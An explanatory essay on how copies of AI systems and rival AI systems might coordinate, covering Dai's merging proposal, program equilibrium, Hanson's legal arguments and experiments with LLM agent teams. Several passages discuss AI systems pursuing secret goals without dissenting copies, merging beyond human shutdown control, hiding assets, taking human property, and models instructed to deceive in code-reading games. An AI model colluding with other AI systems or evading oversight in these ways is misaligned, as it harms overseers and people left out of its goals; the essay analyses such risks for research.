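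The early evidence is mostly about ordinary computers. In the 1980s a system at the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. The four largest American retailers' share of sales has risen from less than 15% in the 1970s to over 40% now, though large retailers also have advantages other than computers, such as buying in bulk. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking investment in information technology to growing concentration, but they warn that these trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI. The most direct trial they mention is a small online shop in which Anthropic let a language model make every key decision, and which failed to make a profit.

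### Shared goals

Copying an AI reproduces whatever goals it has, which may not be the goals its makers intended. According to Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, people currently know less about predicting and controlling advanced AI systems than about predicting and controlling each other, though this could eventually change. If ten thousand human employees receive a harmful order, there's a fair chance that somebody will refuse or tell a journalist. Bostrom points out that an AI system with perfectly loyal parts could more easily pursue secret goals over a long time. The lack of disgruntled employees therefore helps the AI but may endanger everyone else, including the company's owners.

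Patel acknowledges that the principal-agent problem, which disappears between managers and workers in his company, gets worse between managers and owners, because the AI managers suddenly know everything while the shareholders know "roughly nothing". Owners could insist on understanding each major decision before they approve it, but the company would spend much of its time waiting for them. They could hire another AI to check the first, but a copy would share any bad intentions, and they couldn't verify the loyalty of a different system either.

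The copies might not keep the same goals either. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, a reply to Shulman's paper, the economist Robin Hanson describes the intuition behind shared values as the idea that values fit in a small file, which every part of a large mind could use with very few resources. Hanson doubts that values separate so neatly from the rest of a mind. As parts of a large system adapt to different local circumstances, their values may change too, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of resources. Dai thinks the problem is worse for emulated people than for AGI. A company that picks the best emulation for each job ends up with many different people, while copies of an AGI could probably specialise and keep their values. But if Hanson is right about how minds work, any training that gives an AGI new skills could also change its goals.

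Hanson also questions how much shared goals would add. Farmers have long worked hard and used land efficiently without sharing a landlord's values, because they would otherwise have gone hungry or lost out to better farmers. Property, contracts and trade could give emulations most of the benefits of shared goals. An organisation of copies would need property rights anyway, to protect itself from copies of somebody else. He accepts that copies trained for the same job would coordinate somewhat better than strangers, but sees no reason why this would extend to a whole civilisation.

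### Shared knowledge

Two copies know the same things only at the moment of copying. If one spends a month with customers in Lagos and the other in a chip factory, each learns things the other doesn't know. Their concepts may also diverge, so that "defect" means a late delivery to one and a scratched wafer to the other. The company could forbid its copies to revise their basic concepts, but that would severely limit what they could learn. Or it could regularly synchronise them, which might mean moving an enormous amount of data. These differences may not be a fundamental barrier, because people work together with much less shared understanding. A surgeon, for example, can ask for blood tests without knowing all the chemistry the laboratory knows. Nobody knows how the differences would affect very complex tasks.

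Communication takes computing power that the copies could otherwise use for work. Suppose each copy spends 1% of its time keeping each of the others informed. A team of k copies then does as much work as k × (1 − 0.01(k − 1)) copies that never communicate. Ten copies do the work of about nine. Output peaks at roughly 50 copies, which do the work of about 25. A hundred copies spend 99% of their time on messages and together do the work of one. If keeping each colleague informed took only 0.1% of a copy's time, output would peak at about 500 copies doing the work of 250, and adding more copies would still reduce it.

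A sensible company would limit which copies talk to each other. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count n(n − 1) links in a fully decentralised organisation with n members, but only n in one where everybody reports to a centre. For 1,000 copies, that means 1,000 links instead of 999,000. But the centre has to read the reports. If a million copies each wrote 1,000 words a day, it would receive a billion words a day, or around two million pages. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig say recent models can take in at most a couple of thousand pages at once. Other copies would have to summarise the reports, and others would have to summarise the summaries, which would bring back something like middle management. These managers would be fast and honest, but some information would be lost in every summary.

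Patel would have the central AI learn directly from the copies' experience, with fewer written reports. He adds in a footnote that a company might want to keep some limits on communication, because having to be brief makes the sender work out what matters. If so, sharing everything is not ideal, and the company has to decide what each copy needs to know.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah raised this problem with Dai while preparing a summary of the post for his newsletter. In his experience of large companies, his aims had not conflicted with the company's, but its plan was so large and complex that he could not easily understand it. Perfectly loyal workers might face the same difficulty. Dai replied that a company could run its divisions almost like separate businesses and have a chief executive look for the few occasions when coordinating them was worthwhile. The discussion persuaded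 Shah that conflicting aims are a significantly bigger problem for companies than complexity. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had written that even perfectly matched values were compatible with "quite poor coordination" and had not replied when Dai asked him what else good coordination needed.

In *AGIs as collectives* (2020), Richard Ngo argues that a group of AIs would need norms and structures for working together, just as a well-run debate helps people judge competing claims. The group could redesign these structures much more easily than people can redesign a brain. But Ngo expects such a group to be hard to train, because when a thousand copies finish a project, it may be unclear which of them deserve the credit. If one copy tries a new skill and disrupts the others, the group's results get worse, and training may teach that copy to stop trying. Copies of a model that has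 only ever worked alone may be especially poor at working together, even though they are identical.

Hanson expects that copies adapted to different jobs may have no easy way to combine everything they have learned in one mind. If a company allowed only one standard version, its workers would be decent at every job but worse at each than a specialist. Patel's distilled specialists avoid this loss, but they are no longer identical, so the company gives up some of the easy communication that was the reason for using copies.

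### Shared errors

Copying an AI can also copy its blind spots, which limits how well copies can check each other's work. Suppose a reviewer misses one in ten of the serious flaws in a contract. Two such reviewers would both miss only one in a hundred if their mistakes were independent. Two copies that overlook exactly the same flaws would still miss one in ten, and so would a thousand copies. Real copies probably fall between these cases, since they can read different documents or approach a problem in different ways. Researchers have begun to measure how strongly their mistakes coincide. Human colleagues share blind spots too, but they usually have more varied educations and careers.

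A company therefore needs some way to discover mistakes that all its members share. Gwern Branwen's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* treats markets as such a check on planning. Managers can plan efficiently inside a company, but profits and losses eventually show whether the plans were good. Patel accepts this and calls the market a slower but unbiased "outer feedback loop". He concludes that one company need not take over the whole economy, because a company that grows too large risks losing touch with market feedback.

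Shah and Dai disagreed about how much of this check would survive inside a giant company. Shah worried that its divisions would no longer compete with outside firms, so there would be no rival's results to show that a division was doing badly. Dai answered that each division could keep its own accounts, and the company could close any that lost money without helping the others enough to justify the loss. He admitted that this help might be hard to measure. Shah thought this a good point, but he had imagined each division becoming the only supplier in its field, which might leave the company with nothing to compare it with. The division's profit would also depend on the prices it charged other divisions, which the company itself would set.

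Customers are another problem for anyone hoping to replace the market. Dai gives the example of a monopolist who wants to charge each buyer just under what the product is worth to them. Buyers won't reveal this, because they would then pay more. Copies can ask one another for such information and expect an honest answer, but their customers are still people with reasons to keep it to themselves. So the company would have to put products on sale and see who buys them. It could test a thousand products at once, a real advantage over a human company, but it would still have to wait while people used them.

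### How large such a company could become

The size of companies depends on more than efficiency. Shah pointed out that monopolies often want to merge even now and that the law stops them. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig add that privacy rules can prevent a company from collecting all its data in one place, and that laws on medicine, finance and transport may continue to require human oversight. People may also want a human judge or pilot even if a machine would do the job better.

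Dai initially expected laws against very large companies to weaken. He thought countries had adopted them partly because such companies were inefficient, and AGI would remove the inefficiency. A country that put its whole economy under one AGI could then outcompete the others. He soon added that voters' fear of concentrated power also supported these laws and would remain. Shah doubted that countries compete on efficiency as companies do, since a badly run country doesn't go out of business. He agreed that direct military competition would push countries towards centralisation. Dai thought that countries which resisted centralisation would gradually lose resources and bargaining power even in peacetime. But he recalled that many Western intellectuals had once expected central planning to outperform markets, on theoretical grounds, and called this a cautionary tale for predictions like his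 own.

The risk of repeating that mistake seems greatest for the claim that one AGI should run everything, which depends on several untested assumptions. It's easier to believe that companies of copies would spend less on supervision and grow larger than today's companies. If several countries or companies each relied on copies of a different AI, each would be united internally but would still have to deal with rivals that had different goals.

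## Two AI systems with different goals reaching an agreement

AI systems built by rival companies or governments would not start out with the same goal, as copies of one AI do. They could still avoid many coordination problems if they found an easy way to make and keep agreements. Wei Dai proposed one before such systems existed.

### Trading or merging

*Trade or merge?* (Dai, 2008) begins with a trade-off much like the one Coase described. Two companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts, while two that merge take on the lasting principal-agent problems of a larger company.

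Dai thought two AI systems would find merging much more attractive. They could build a successor together and then give it all their information and physical assets. It would have no private aims, so nobody would need to supervise it afterwards. The two systems would only have to check it during construction, which Dai thought much easier than finding out what code an existing rival is running.

One AI system might run a port and try to move as much freight as possible, while another protects the fish in the same bay. As trading partners, they would negotiate over every dredging season and watch each other for cheating. If they merged, there would be no contract to break, because the combined system would weigh freight against fish in each decision.

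Dai inferred that any society of AI systems might merge voluntarily until only one was left. Minds that couldn't merge but could edit themselves might all adopt a common goal, if a trusted third party checked that each had done so. That process might stop at two groups, because no third party would be left. In 2019 he argued in *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* that AI systems would probably coordinate more easily than people and on a larger scale. He added that a system which people can shut down or alter may be unable to merge with one that they can't. Its makers would then have to choose between keeping that control and letting it compete on equal terms.

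Merging would shorten the negotiations between the two systems, but not the permission time if the port's owners had to approve the transfer.

Bargaining settles the terms of a deal, and enforcement makes the parties keep to them. Dai's proposal is mainly a method of enforcement.

### Why they might fight anyway

Suppose systems A and B both want a group of data centres worth 10 to either of them. If they fight, A wins all of them with probability 0.9, and each side uses up resources worth 1. The fight could be a price war, a lawsuit or an armed attack. Fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 to A and 0.1 × 10 − 1 = 0 to B, so any split that gives A between 8 and 10 is at least as good for both as fighting. Together they gain 2 by agreeing, which is the value of the resources they would have used in the fight.

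The political scientist Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, showed that such a range exists very generally. If A would win with probability p, and the costs of war to the two sides are c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace whenever A's share lies between

p − c_A and p + c_B

This comes to 0.8 and 1 in the example. The result assumes that the sides don't enjoy gambling and can divide the prize as finely as they like. Because war always involves some loss, an explanation of why a country fought has to show why the two sides didn't agree on a split that would have left both better off, and not just that the country expected to gain. Fearon considers three explanations.

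The sides may have private information. Suppose B has a secret defence that raises its chance of winning to 40%. B now won't accept less than 3, but A still believes it has a 90% chance of winning and demands at least 8. Those demands add up to 11, which is more than the prize of 10. B could tell A about the defence, but B would have reason to make the same claim even if it had no defence. A real defence might also stop working once A knew about it.

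AI systems might handle this better than generals. They could agree on a way to check B's claim, and A could commit in advance to offering more if the check confirms it. But even proposing the check would reveal that there is something to find. Fearon also points out that fully rational parties with the same information should agree on the odds, whereas real analysts may disagree because the world is so complicated. Greater intelligence would reduce such disagreement only if forecasting didn't also become harder, and a conflict between two very capable systems might be extremely hard to forecast.

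A promise that nobody can enforce may also lead to war, even when neither side has secrets. Suppose B will finish a chip factory within a year and will then win a war half the time. If the data centres produce nothing of value until next year, A can expect 8 from fighting now. If it waits, fighting will be worth 4 to B by next year, so B won't let A have more than 6. B would promise today to take only 1, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once the factory was running, so A attacks. Fearon argues that preventive wars arise from this inability to make a binding promise, and that a shift in power alone is not enough to cause one. The problem could be severe between AI systems, whose abilities may change within months. A merger today would solve it, because the factory would belong to the joint system before it was finished.

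The third explanation is that the prize cannot be divided. A dispute over which prince should have the Spanish throne set off the Franco-Prussian War, and probably nobody considered having the candidates take turns. Fearon finds this explanation the least convincing, because the parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to other issues or draw lots, as Mafia bosses apparently did to share out construction contracts.

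In the data-centre example, A and B could roll a ten-sided die that gives A the prize on nine of its faces. The roll is worth 9 to A and 1 to B, which is 1 more than each would get from a fight. But if B wins the roll, A can attack anyway, which would raise A's overall chance of getting the prize to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 99%. Powell (2006) concludes that indivisible stakes should count as a commitment problem. The die illustrates this because the parties can find a fair way to allocate the prize but can't make the loser accept the result.

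### The weight in a merged goal

A utility function assigns a number to every outcome according to how well it meets a goal. If A and B have the utility functions U_A and U_B, their merged system could maximise

U = w × U_A + (1 − w) × U_B

where w is a number between 0 and 1. A would like w to be close to 1 and B would like it to be close to 0. Merging would make them stick to whichever weight they choose, but they still have to choose it, and their bargaining power matters as much here as it did when they were dividing the data centres.

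The formula can also produce a surprisingly one-sided split. If each system's utility is the amount it receives, a merged system with w = 0.6 gives everything to A, because a unit given to A counts for more than a unit given to B, and one with w = 0.4 gives everything to B. To get a compromise, the two systems could choose the weight at random, for example with a 90% chance of w = 1. This works like the ten-sided die, except that the loser would already have given up the means to contest the result.

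If extra units matter less to a system the more it already has, the weight gives each system a share. Suppose each system's utility is the square root of the amount it receives. Then w = 2/3 gives A 8 units and B 2, while w = 3/4 gives A 9 and B 1. If the systems disagree about who gets that one unit, they will also disagree about the weight, by one twelfth.

Utilities have no natural unit, which makes the argument harder to settle. If A multiplied all its utilities by ten, it would make the same choices, but at the same w its goal would count ten times as much in the merged system. A and B therefore have to agree on a scale before a weight means anything. They also have to combine their beliefs. Dai said in 2008 that the merged system would use a mixture of their probabilities as well as their goals. If A thinks a flood is likely and B doesn't, they must settle how likely the merged system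 should consider a flood.

### Programs that read each other

Two systems may be able to make a binding agreement without merging if each can read the program that will act for the other. The standard test is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. With commonly used payoffs, the results are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
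|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 each | 0 for you, 5 for the other |
| You defect | 5 for you, 0 for the other | 1 each |

Whatever the other player does, you get more by defecting. If both players reason this way, they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) lets players submit computer programs instead of moves, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. Tennenholtz's solution is a program that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit it, the texts match and each player gets 3. If one player submits a different program, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by changing programs, so the pair is called a program equilibrium. The program works like the promise "I will if you will", except that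 the condition is part of the move itself, so neither player has to go first.

Tennenholtz extended the method to games with any number of players. He proved that programs can enforce any achievable result that gives each player at least as much as it could secure if the others tried to hold it down. They do this by punishing any player who submits a text different from the agreed one. If A and B turned their dispute into such a game, and neither could do worse than fight, programs could enforce an 8–2 split, a 9–1 split or any other split in the range. But if A submitted the 9–1 program and B the 8–2 program, the texts would differ and each program would punish the other player. A and B would therefore have to agree on a split before programs could enforce it.

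Exact matching is also fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of a programmer who adds an irrelevant comment to one copy. The program behaves as before, but the other copy no longer recognises it and defects.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) describes a program called FairBot, which searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. As long as its logic proves only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

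When two FairBots meet, each seems to be waiting for the other. If they tried to predict each other by simulation, they would go on forever, since each would have to simulate the other simulating it. Proof avoids the loop because of a result in logic known as Löb's theorem. Roughly, if a formal system can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. The argument for two FairBots goes like this:

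1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots cooperate".
2. If S has a proof, each FairBot can find a proof that the other cooperates.
3. Each then cooperates, because that is its rule, so S is true.
4. The formal system can carry out steps 2 and 3 itself, so it proves "if S has a proof, then S is true".
5. By Löb's theorem it also proves S. Both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate even if different people wrote them in different programming languages. However, FairBot cooperates with programs that cooperate whatever it does, when it would gain more by defecting. A stricter version, PrudentBot, also checks that the other program would defect against one that always defects. It cooperates with FairBot and with itself but defects against unconditional cooperators.

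Real programs can't search forever for a proof. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that look only for proofs up to a fixed length, and verifies its results with proof-checking software. Two such programs still cooperate if the limit is high enough. However, these proofs are about a few lines of code, and nobody knows how to produce one about a modern AI model.

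### Objections to cheap agreements

An AI system can show its rival one program and run another. Tennenholtz's setting avoids this with a shared computer that runs exactly the programs the players submitted, but rival AI systems would have to trust whoever operated it. Dai suggests that they build a new system together, so that both can watch what goes into it. They could then transfer their assets to it in a hundred small steps, so that a cheat could take only about 1% at a time. But they can transfer only the assets they admit to having. If one of them has hidden a copy of itself and a warehouse of chips, it can complete all hundred steps and still be ready to fight.

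Current AI models also have no explicit utility function to copy into a formula. *Why should we expect AIs to coordinate well*, a LessWrong discussion, opens with a post that compares AI systems reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at one another's brain scans. AI systems would need much better methods for working out what goes on inside a model. They might instead run a copy of a rival in a sealed environment and see what it does, but keeping such a test secure should be as hard for them as it is for people.

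Dai answered in that discussion that he expects systems that improve themselves to end up with explicit values, because these would protect them from manipulation and unintended change and make coordination easier. He also thinks that systems without utility functions could negotiate and jointly build a successor whose values are a compromise. The closest human equivalent is raising children together, but Dai expects building a joint successor to be much easier and more effective for AI systems.

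The second answer is stronger because it doesn't require anyone to extract a formula from a neural network. But the two systems would have to know how to build a successor that reliably has the values they agreed on, which AI developers can't yet do. If AI systems learn how before people do, Dai's proposal becomes much more plausible, and more worrying for people whose values aren't part of the compromise.

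Another difficulty is that either system can gain by threatening the other. Suppose that A and B always split the difference, so A gets 9 of the 10 units. B could build a weapon that raises A's losses from fighting from 1 unit to 4. Fighting would then be worth 5 to A, the range would run from 5 to 10, and the midpoint would fall to 7.5. B would gain 1.5 units without producing anything, so it would benefit from building the weapon if doing so used fewer units than that. A has similar incentives, and the two could use up much of what they hoped to save by agreeing.

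Supporters of merging reply that the systems could account for possible weapons when choosing the weight, so neither would need to build them. That works if they agree on what each could have built, but it rewards a system for being able to do damage. Nobody has found a satisfactory general rule for separating fair bargaining from extortion.

Even if all these problems have solutions, AI systems may find them slowly. Today's systems can't merge, and some critics expect AI systems to get better at cooperating gradually and at different rates. People would then see control becoming concentrated and might have time to respond. But they might also hand over important decisions when AI systems coordinated only slightly better than people do.

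Dai argues more generally that designers can try out far more kinds of mind than evolution did, and that competition will favour those that coordinate well. His claim is about where this process ends, so it is compatible with gradual progress. Both he and the critics could be right, because the critics are mostly concerned with how much warning people would get.

### Experiments with language models

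Language models can already read and write short programs, so part of the theory can be tested. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first gave a range of models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They asked whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the comments were removed and the names of the strategies disguised, and 84% of the time when every name in the code was a meaningless string. Models did worse on strategies that act partly at random.

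Whether 88% is good enough depends on the payoffs. If a reader plays one round, cooperates whenever it judges the other program to be cooperative, and is right with probability q, a cooperative program scores 3q on average and a defecting one scores 5(1 − q) + q = 5 − 4q. Cooperating is the better choice if q is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the reward for successful cheating were 50 instead of 5, the reader would have to be right more than 96% of the time. The test may also overstate the models' accuracy, because nobody wrote the 239 strategies to deceive them. A rival with a lot at stake would look for code that the reader misjudges. Newer models would probably be better at reading code, but also at writing deceptive code.

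In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had two instances of the language model Kimi-K2 write programs that played a ten-move game against each other, with access to each other's code. Each pairing had ten independent runs of ten rounds. Each instance wrote a new program every round, and could first read its opponent's program from the previous round. The researchers told some instances simply to maximise their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

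Besides the prisoner's dilemma, the programs played a game in which they moved around a grid collecting coloured coins. A player gained a point for collecting a coin of its own colour but lost two points when its opponent collected one of that colour.

Cooperative, deceptive and purely self-interested models all generally scored best against the cooperative ones, which were told not to deceive. The deceptive and self-interested models moderately exploited the cooperative ones, but the deceptive models didn't do much better than their opponents. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to calculate which kind would spread in a large population. They found that the self-interested models would take over in the coin game, while either the cooperative or the deceptive models could take over in the prisoner's dilemma.

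The programs examined their opponents' code mostly in the first round. After that they relied much more on how the opponent had behaved, and in the prisoner's dilemma they became simpler, often returning cooperation for cooperation and defection for defection. People have long kept agreements this way, by dealing with each other repeatedly. So the experiment gives only limited support to the idea that being able to read each other's code gives AI systems a special advantage.

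The task was also easier for the models because they saw all of the opponent's code, there were only two players, and their training data contained a great deal about the prisoner's dilemma. Each model exposed only a short program it had written, not its own workings, so a company run by people could make the same kind of commitment by hiring a programmer.

Full access to a rival's code is rare outside such experiments. Duclaux and colleagues therefore ran simulations in which each program received only a set of probabilities about which program it was facing. When programs could learn more about each other, they could sustain more cooperation, and more of it survived as successful programs spread. These were simple programs rather than language models, so the result is better evidence for the theory than for how deployed systems will behave. Still, it suggests that people have some control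 over whether AI systems cooperate, since they can often decide how much the systems know about one another. They may want to limit that knowledge when one system's job is to check another's work.

### Whether their laws would protect people

Robin Hanson doesn't think people need AI systems to share their values. His *Prefer Law To Values* compares a world of vastly more capable robots to a foreign country where a couple plans to retire. The couple has few skills to offer there, so they care most that the locals respect their property. If the robots kept the peace among themselves with the same laws that protected people, people could live comfortably on their savings in a world they barely understood.

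The robots would need a reason not to change those laws, and Hanson suggests one in *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*. A group that plans to rob another makes everyone else wonder who will be next, and a victim with many ties to the rest of society can find allies or retaliate. He sees no more reason for well-integrated robots to exterminate people than for people today to exterminate retirees, provided the robots gain power gradually and respect the law at every step.

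*Might law save us from uncaring AI* compares what an AI system would gain by taking human property with what the theft would cost it. Suppose a farm is worth 100 to an AI system but would produce only 20 in its human owner's hands. Taking the farm is worthwhile if the theft costs less than 80. A shared legal system can push the cost above that, because the thief would have to contend with all the other AI systems whose property depends on the same rules.

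Dai doubted Hanson because merging would remove those other systems. If AI systems could easily combine their goals, they would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, let alone the particular laws that people rely on. A single merged system could take the farm without alarming anyone able to stop it. Dai concluded that if AI systems are likely to have this ability, trying to protect people by preserving today's legal institutions would probably be futile.

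His conclusion depends on how far the merging goes. If hidden assets or disputes over the weights left five large systems separate, they would still need rules about property and contracts, and those rules might also protect people. But the five systems could agree on rules that applied only to one another.

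## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Agents that share a goal can still misread messages, duplicate work or wait for each other. Researchers can measure how much these problems hurt performance by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team. In most such experiments, the team members are copies of one language model with the same overall task, so a conflict of interest is unlikely to explain why a team does worse than one agent.

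### One agent against four kinds of team

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- In an independent team, the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them.
- In a centralised team, one agent, the orchestrator, divides up the task, checks the others' results and combines them.
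- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task with one another over several rounds.
- A hybrid team has an orchestrator but also lets members exchange some messages directly.

The researchers tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. The strongest models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. There were 260 configurations, each combining one model, one design and one benchmark. Every design had the same tools, prompts and computing budget, which averaged 4,800 tokens (the words and word fragments that a language model reads and writes) per task. A team therefore had to use part of its budget for internal messages, while a single agent could use all of it on the task.

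| Tasks | Single agent's success rate | Best team, relative change | Worst team, relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% (centralised) | +57% (independent) |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% (decentralised) | −35% (independent) |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% (decentralised) | −11% (independent) |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% (independent) | −19.2% (centralised) |
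| Repairing software | 52.2% | −2.1% (hybrid) | −14.9% (independent) |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% (hybrid) | −70.0% (independent) |

Using a team instead of a single agent raised the share of tasks completed from 34.9% to 63.1% in the best case and lowered it from 56.8% to 17.0% in the worst. Averaged over all benchmarks and team designs, teams did 0.3% worse than single agents.

Financial questions divide naturally into separate tasks. To assess a merger, one agent can follow the news and the regulators, another can read the companies' official filings, and a third can consider the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combines their findings. A single agent ran these searches one after another, and they were too narrow.

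The planning tasks come from the video game Minecraft, where players combine materials to make objects. To make a wall out of a stone called diorite, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the blocks into place and made the wall. A centralised team had one agent research the recipe, another check the inventory and a third make the wall. The first two jobs did not need separate agents, because looking up a recipe takes one step and all the agents could already see the inventory, but the team still used tokens to assign and report them. Each step also depended on the one before, so the agents could not save time by working at the same time.

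The researchers drew these explanations from records of what the agents did. The explanations are convincing for the examples, but the researchers did not test them more directly by varying how easily one task could be divided.

Messages also multiply as a team grows. A single agent needed 7.2 turns on average, a turn being one round of reasoning and response. Centralised teams needed 27.7 and hybrid teams 44.3. Kim and colleagues fitted the formula

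turns = 2.72 × (n + 0.5)^1.724

where n is the number of agents. Doubling a large team multiplies its turns by about 3.3. A team of ten would need about 157 turns, so if it spread 4,800 tokens evenly over them, it would have about 31 tokens for each turn, or roughly one sentence. A single agent would have 667. The researchers conclude that under a fixed budget each agent has too little left for reasoning once a team has more than three or four members. But 4,800 tokens is a small budget, and a company in a hurry could simply pay for more.

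### Errors that nobody checks

Kim and colleagues also report that errors grew by a factor of 17.2 in independent teams and 4.4 in centralised ones, relative to a single agent. If one member of an independent team misreads a company's revenue, the wrong figure goes straight into the final answer. In a centralised team, an orchestrator can compare the figure with the other members' work and ask for a correction. In 24.1% of cases, agents in independent teams left out information they had already established, compared with 8.3% in centralised teams.

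Independent teams failed 63.0% of the time and single agents 53.4%, so the teams failed 1.18 times as often. The factor of 17.2 is an estimate, based on the records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation their coordination failures caused, not how many more wrong answers they gave. Once the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, error amplification had no significant effect on success by itself, although it seemed to do more harm on tasks that a single agent already did well.

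The independent team is also a weak baseline. Its members could have voted on the answer, a simple check that requires no discussion. Decentralised teams, which have no orchestrator but let members challenge each other's claims, had the highest average success rate of any design, at 47.7%, compared with 46.6% for single agents and 46.3% for centralised teams. The results are therefore better evidence that checking helps than that central control does.

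### When a single agent is good enough

Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could complete about 45% of the tasks. When one agent already performs well, other agents have less to improve, but the coordination overhead remains.

Suppose a team completes 18% of the tasks a single agent would fail, and fails 22% of the tasks the single agent would complete. If the single agent succeeds 30% of the time, the team gains 12.6 percentage points and loses 6.6. At a 70% success rate, the team gains 5.4 points and loses 15.4. The gains and losses are equal when the single agent's success rate is 18/(18 + 22), or 45%. I chose these rates to match the threshold, and real rates would vary with the task.

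In a check that used only software repair and command-line tasks, the threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 94% of the combinations of model and benchmark. The office tasks in the main results are an exception, because single agents completed 62.9% of them and decentralised teams still did slightly better. The 2026 journal version of the study, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, calls the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle".

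As models improve, single agents will succeed more than 45% of the time on more of today's tasks, and teams may become less useful for those tasks. But people will probably also start giving agents harder tasks, on which a single agent succeeds less often. The rule also assumes equal budgets, so it doesn't show that a team with ten times the computing power of a single agent would do worse.

Kim and colleagues combined their findings in an equation that predicts success from a model's general ability, the number of agents, the number of tools and measures of coordination. When they tested it on configurations they had left out when fitting it, the equation explained about 37% of the variation in success (a cross-validated R² of 0.373).

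A much simpler equation using only general ability, tools and the number of agents reached 0.360. Adding sixteen terms, including all the measures of coordination, raised this by only 0.013. The full equation did better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of held-out configurations. But those configurations came from the same six benchmarks, and the equation was much less reliable at predicting success rates on an unfamiliar kind of task. On two benchmarks, each configuration had only 20 tasks, so its measured success rate could easily be off by 20 percentage points.

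### How many independent opinions a team has

Even a team with a large budget gains little from checking if its members all make the same mistakes. A formula from survey statistics shows how much evidence such a team has. Suppose N agents each estimate a quantity, each estimate has variance σ², and every pair of estimates has correlation ρ. The variance of their sum is Nσ² from the individual estimates plus N(N − 1)ρσ² from the pairs. Dividing by N² gives the variance of the average:

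(σ²/N) × (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

The average of M independent estimates would have variance σ²/M. Setting the two expressions equal gives

M = N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

This is the effective team size, the number of independent agents that would supply as much independent evidence as the N correlated ones.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, applied the formula to teams of up to 30 language models. They found a correlation of about 0.81 among agents debating difficult science questions, which would give a team of 30 an effective size of 30/24.49, or about 1.2. With a correlation of 0.1, it would be 7.7. If the correlation stays the same as the team grows, the effective size cannot exceed 1/ρ, so a million agents with a correlation of 0.81 would supply only about as much evidence as 1.2 independent ones.

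Debate can reduce the effective size because agents tend to adopt the most common answer. Bertalanič and Fortuna model this by assuming that each round removes a fraction α of the remaining disagreement. After τ rounds, a correlation that began at ρ₀ becomes

1 − (1 − ρ₀)(1 − α)^τ

If the correlation starts at 0.5 and each round removes 40% of the disagreement, it reaches 0.82 after two rounds. The effective size of a 30-agent team then falls from 1.9 to 1.2. The agents may express more confidence at the end, but much of their agreement comes from copying one another.

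In the experiments, agents first answered alone and then revised their answers twice. On arithmetic word problems, 30 debating agents had an effective size of about 1.8, compared with about 6 for agents that reviewed only their own answers. However, these figures count different answers, and many different answers to an arithmetic problem are just different mistakes. When the researchers instead measured effective size by whether agents were right or wrong on the same problems, it soon stopped growing even without debate.

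Debate also did little harm to accuracy. On the arithmetic problems, success rose from about 10% to between 26% and 28% after revision, a gain of 18.2 percentage points for agents that reviewed their own work and 16.4 for those that debated. Showing agents answers to unrelated problems had about the same effect as showing them their own answers, so most of the improvement seems to come from taking a second look. Debate was a far less efficient way to prompt a second look, using 10 to 45 times as many input tokens for each effective agent.

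Mixing models from different families helped more. Teams made up of Qwen, Llama and Ministral models, which come from three companies, had a correlation of about 0.56 on the science questions. That raises the maximum effective size from 1.2 to 1.8. The companies use different data and training methods, so their models are less likely to share the blind spots that make copies of one model poor reviewers of each other's work.

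Agents can also agree because they are all right. Thirty agents that each give the correct answer 95% of the time will agree on most questions even if their mistakes are independent. A measure based on agreement would give them an effective size of little more than one. Bertalanič and Fortuna found effective sizes close to 1 for some of the stronger models they tested, but this alone doesn't prove that those models are bad at checking each other.

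Most of the models were small, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and every agent in a team answered the same question. A team that divides its labour is different, because 30 agents that each write a different chapter of a manual can produce 30 chapters no matter how correlated their opinions are. The effective team size matters once they review each other's chapters.

### The cheapest team size

*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (Wu, Liang and Hu, 2026) studied divided labour by having teams of one to 32 agents build eight small web applications, including a library system and a cinema booking site. As teams grew, the tokens used per agent fell until there were about eight agents and then rose. Total token use increased throughout.

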